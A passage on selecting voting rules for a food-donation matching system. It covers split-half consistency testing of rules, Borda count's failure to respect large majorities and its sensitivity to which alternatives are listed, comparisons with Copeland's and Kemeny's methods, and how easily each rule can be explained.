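Berker and colleagues propose Aggregation by Consistency, a method that picks a voting rule by comparing each rule's results on two random halves of the voters. A rule that always returns the same ranking would win easily, so they require each rule to treat all alternatives alike. They also count a tied pair as half a disagreement, because otherwise a rule that declared everything tied would get a perfect score.

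No single rule did best in all their experiments. With simulated votes drawn from a Mallows model around a single true ranking, Kemeny's rule was the most consistent. They also tested the rules on reviews of proposals for the ALMA radio telescope, where more than 1,600 reviewers each ranked ten proposals. On these reviews, Borda count did about as well as the best rules tested, and Kemeny's rule did notably worse. But finding the exact Kemeny ranking of so many proposals is very slow, so they used the best one found within 15 minutes. This time limit may explain part of the gap.

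In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings on both halves, but it wasn't always the same rule. In Formula One, recent points systems were more consistent than Borda count.

To test voter models, a designer can split each voter's comparisons in half instead of splitting the electorate. The designer trains a separate set of models on each half and compares the two outcomes under every rule. The half-size models contain about 1.4 times as much random error as the full ones, so the flip rates will be too high, but they can still help rank the rules. Like resampling, this can't reveal errors that both halves share.

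The designer should choose the rule once, using past decisions, and then keep it. Berker and colleagues show that choosing a rule separately for each profile can violate monotonicity. If some voters move an alternative up, the procedure may switch to a different rule that ranks it lower. A recipient could then lose a donation because voters ranked that recipient higher. Fixing the rule in advance also stops whoever runs the system from switching to one that produces the result they want.

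### What Borda count costs

Stability can't be the only standard for choosing a rule. The main objection to Borda count is that it can reject the first choice of a majority, even a very large one when the list of options is long. Suppose 22 of 23 voters rank a pantry first and a shelter second, and the remaining voter ranks the shelter first and the pantry last of 380. The pantry gets 22 × 379 = 8,338 points and the shelter gets 22 × 378 + 379 = 8,695, so the shelter wins even though 22 of the 23 voters prefer the pantry.

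In a list of 380, an alternative is certain to win only if more than 99.7% of voters rank it first. This also gives a voter who can shape her own model, for instance by writing her own scoring rule, a reason to rank a strong rival to her favourite last.

The result of a Borda count also depends on which alternatives are listed. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank five alternatives x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The table shows the results for one voter of each kind, first with all five alternatives and then without u and v.

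| Alternative | Borda points among five | Borda points among three | Copeland wins among five | Copeland wins among three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| y | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| w | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 4 | – | 1 | – |
| v | 2 | – | 0 | – |

Alternative x wins when all five alternatives are available, but y wins when u and v are removed, although neither voter has changed her mind about x and y. Alternative x loses four points because both voters rank it above u and v, while y loses only two because only one voter ranks it above them.

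Copeland's method changes its winner here too, but only because x and y tie head-to-head, so their wins over other alternatives decide the result. When every majority is strict and there is no cycle, removing an alternative can't change the order of the others under any pairwise-majority consistent rule. Under Borda count, it can change the order even then. In the earlier example where three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, removing C changes the Borda winner from B to A.

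Noothigattu and colleagues prove that neither Borda count nor Copeland's method can change in this way when all the rankings come from a single Thurstone-Mosteller model, as they do after merging. Such changes can occur regularly in a system that keeps the voters' models separate, because the eligible recipients vary with opening hours and the type of food. One partial solution is to compute Borda scores over the whole database for each donation and only then remove the ineligible recipients. The order of two recipients then doesn't depend on which others are eligible, though it still depends on which organisations are in the database.

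Defenders of Borda count reply that it measures broad support. A recipient's score reflects its average rank across all voters, so a high score usually means that few voters rank it very low. For a shared service that needs donors, volunteers and recipients to cooperate, broad support may matter more than being a narrow majority's favourite. This argument is less convincing when one voter outweighs 22 others. Lee and colleagues also point out that Borda count is monotonic, and that if two groups of voters each elect the same alternative, the combined group elects it too.

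Borda count and Copeland's method differ little on welfare. Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the two rules have the same upper limit on lost welfare, however many alternatives there are, when there are many voters and their rankings reflect their utilities with a standard kind of random noise.

The food-donation team also chose Borda count because it is easy to explain. The dispatcher's screen shows a recipient's average position in each group, its score next to the maximum possible score, and the features in which it stands out, such as being 8th for driving distance. Ease of explanation is a strong argument against Kemeny's rule, which chooses a whole ranking at once and gives individual recipients no score. It is a weaker argument against Copeland's method, since "it beat 371 of the other 379" is just as easy to understand, and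 the system could show a recipient's standout features under any rule.

Lee and colleagues held a workshop with five participants, including members of every group, to test how people saw Borda count. They explained that higher-ranked options receive more points and that the option with the most points wins, and they left out words like "democratic" and "equal" so they wouldn't influence the answers. They didn't mention that an option can lose even when most voters rank it first. Before choosing Borda count, a designer should show the voters a case like the one with 22 against one and ask which recipient they think should get the food.
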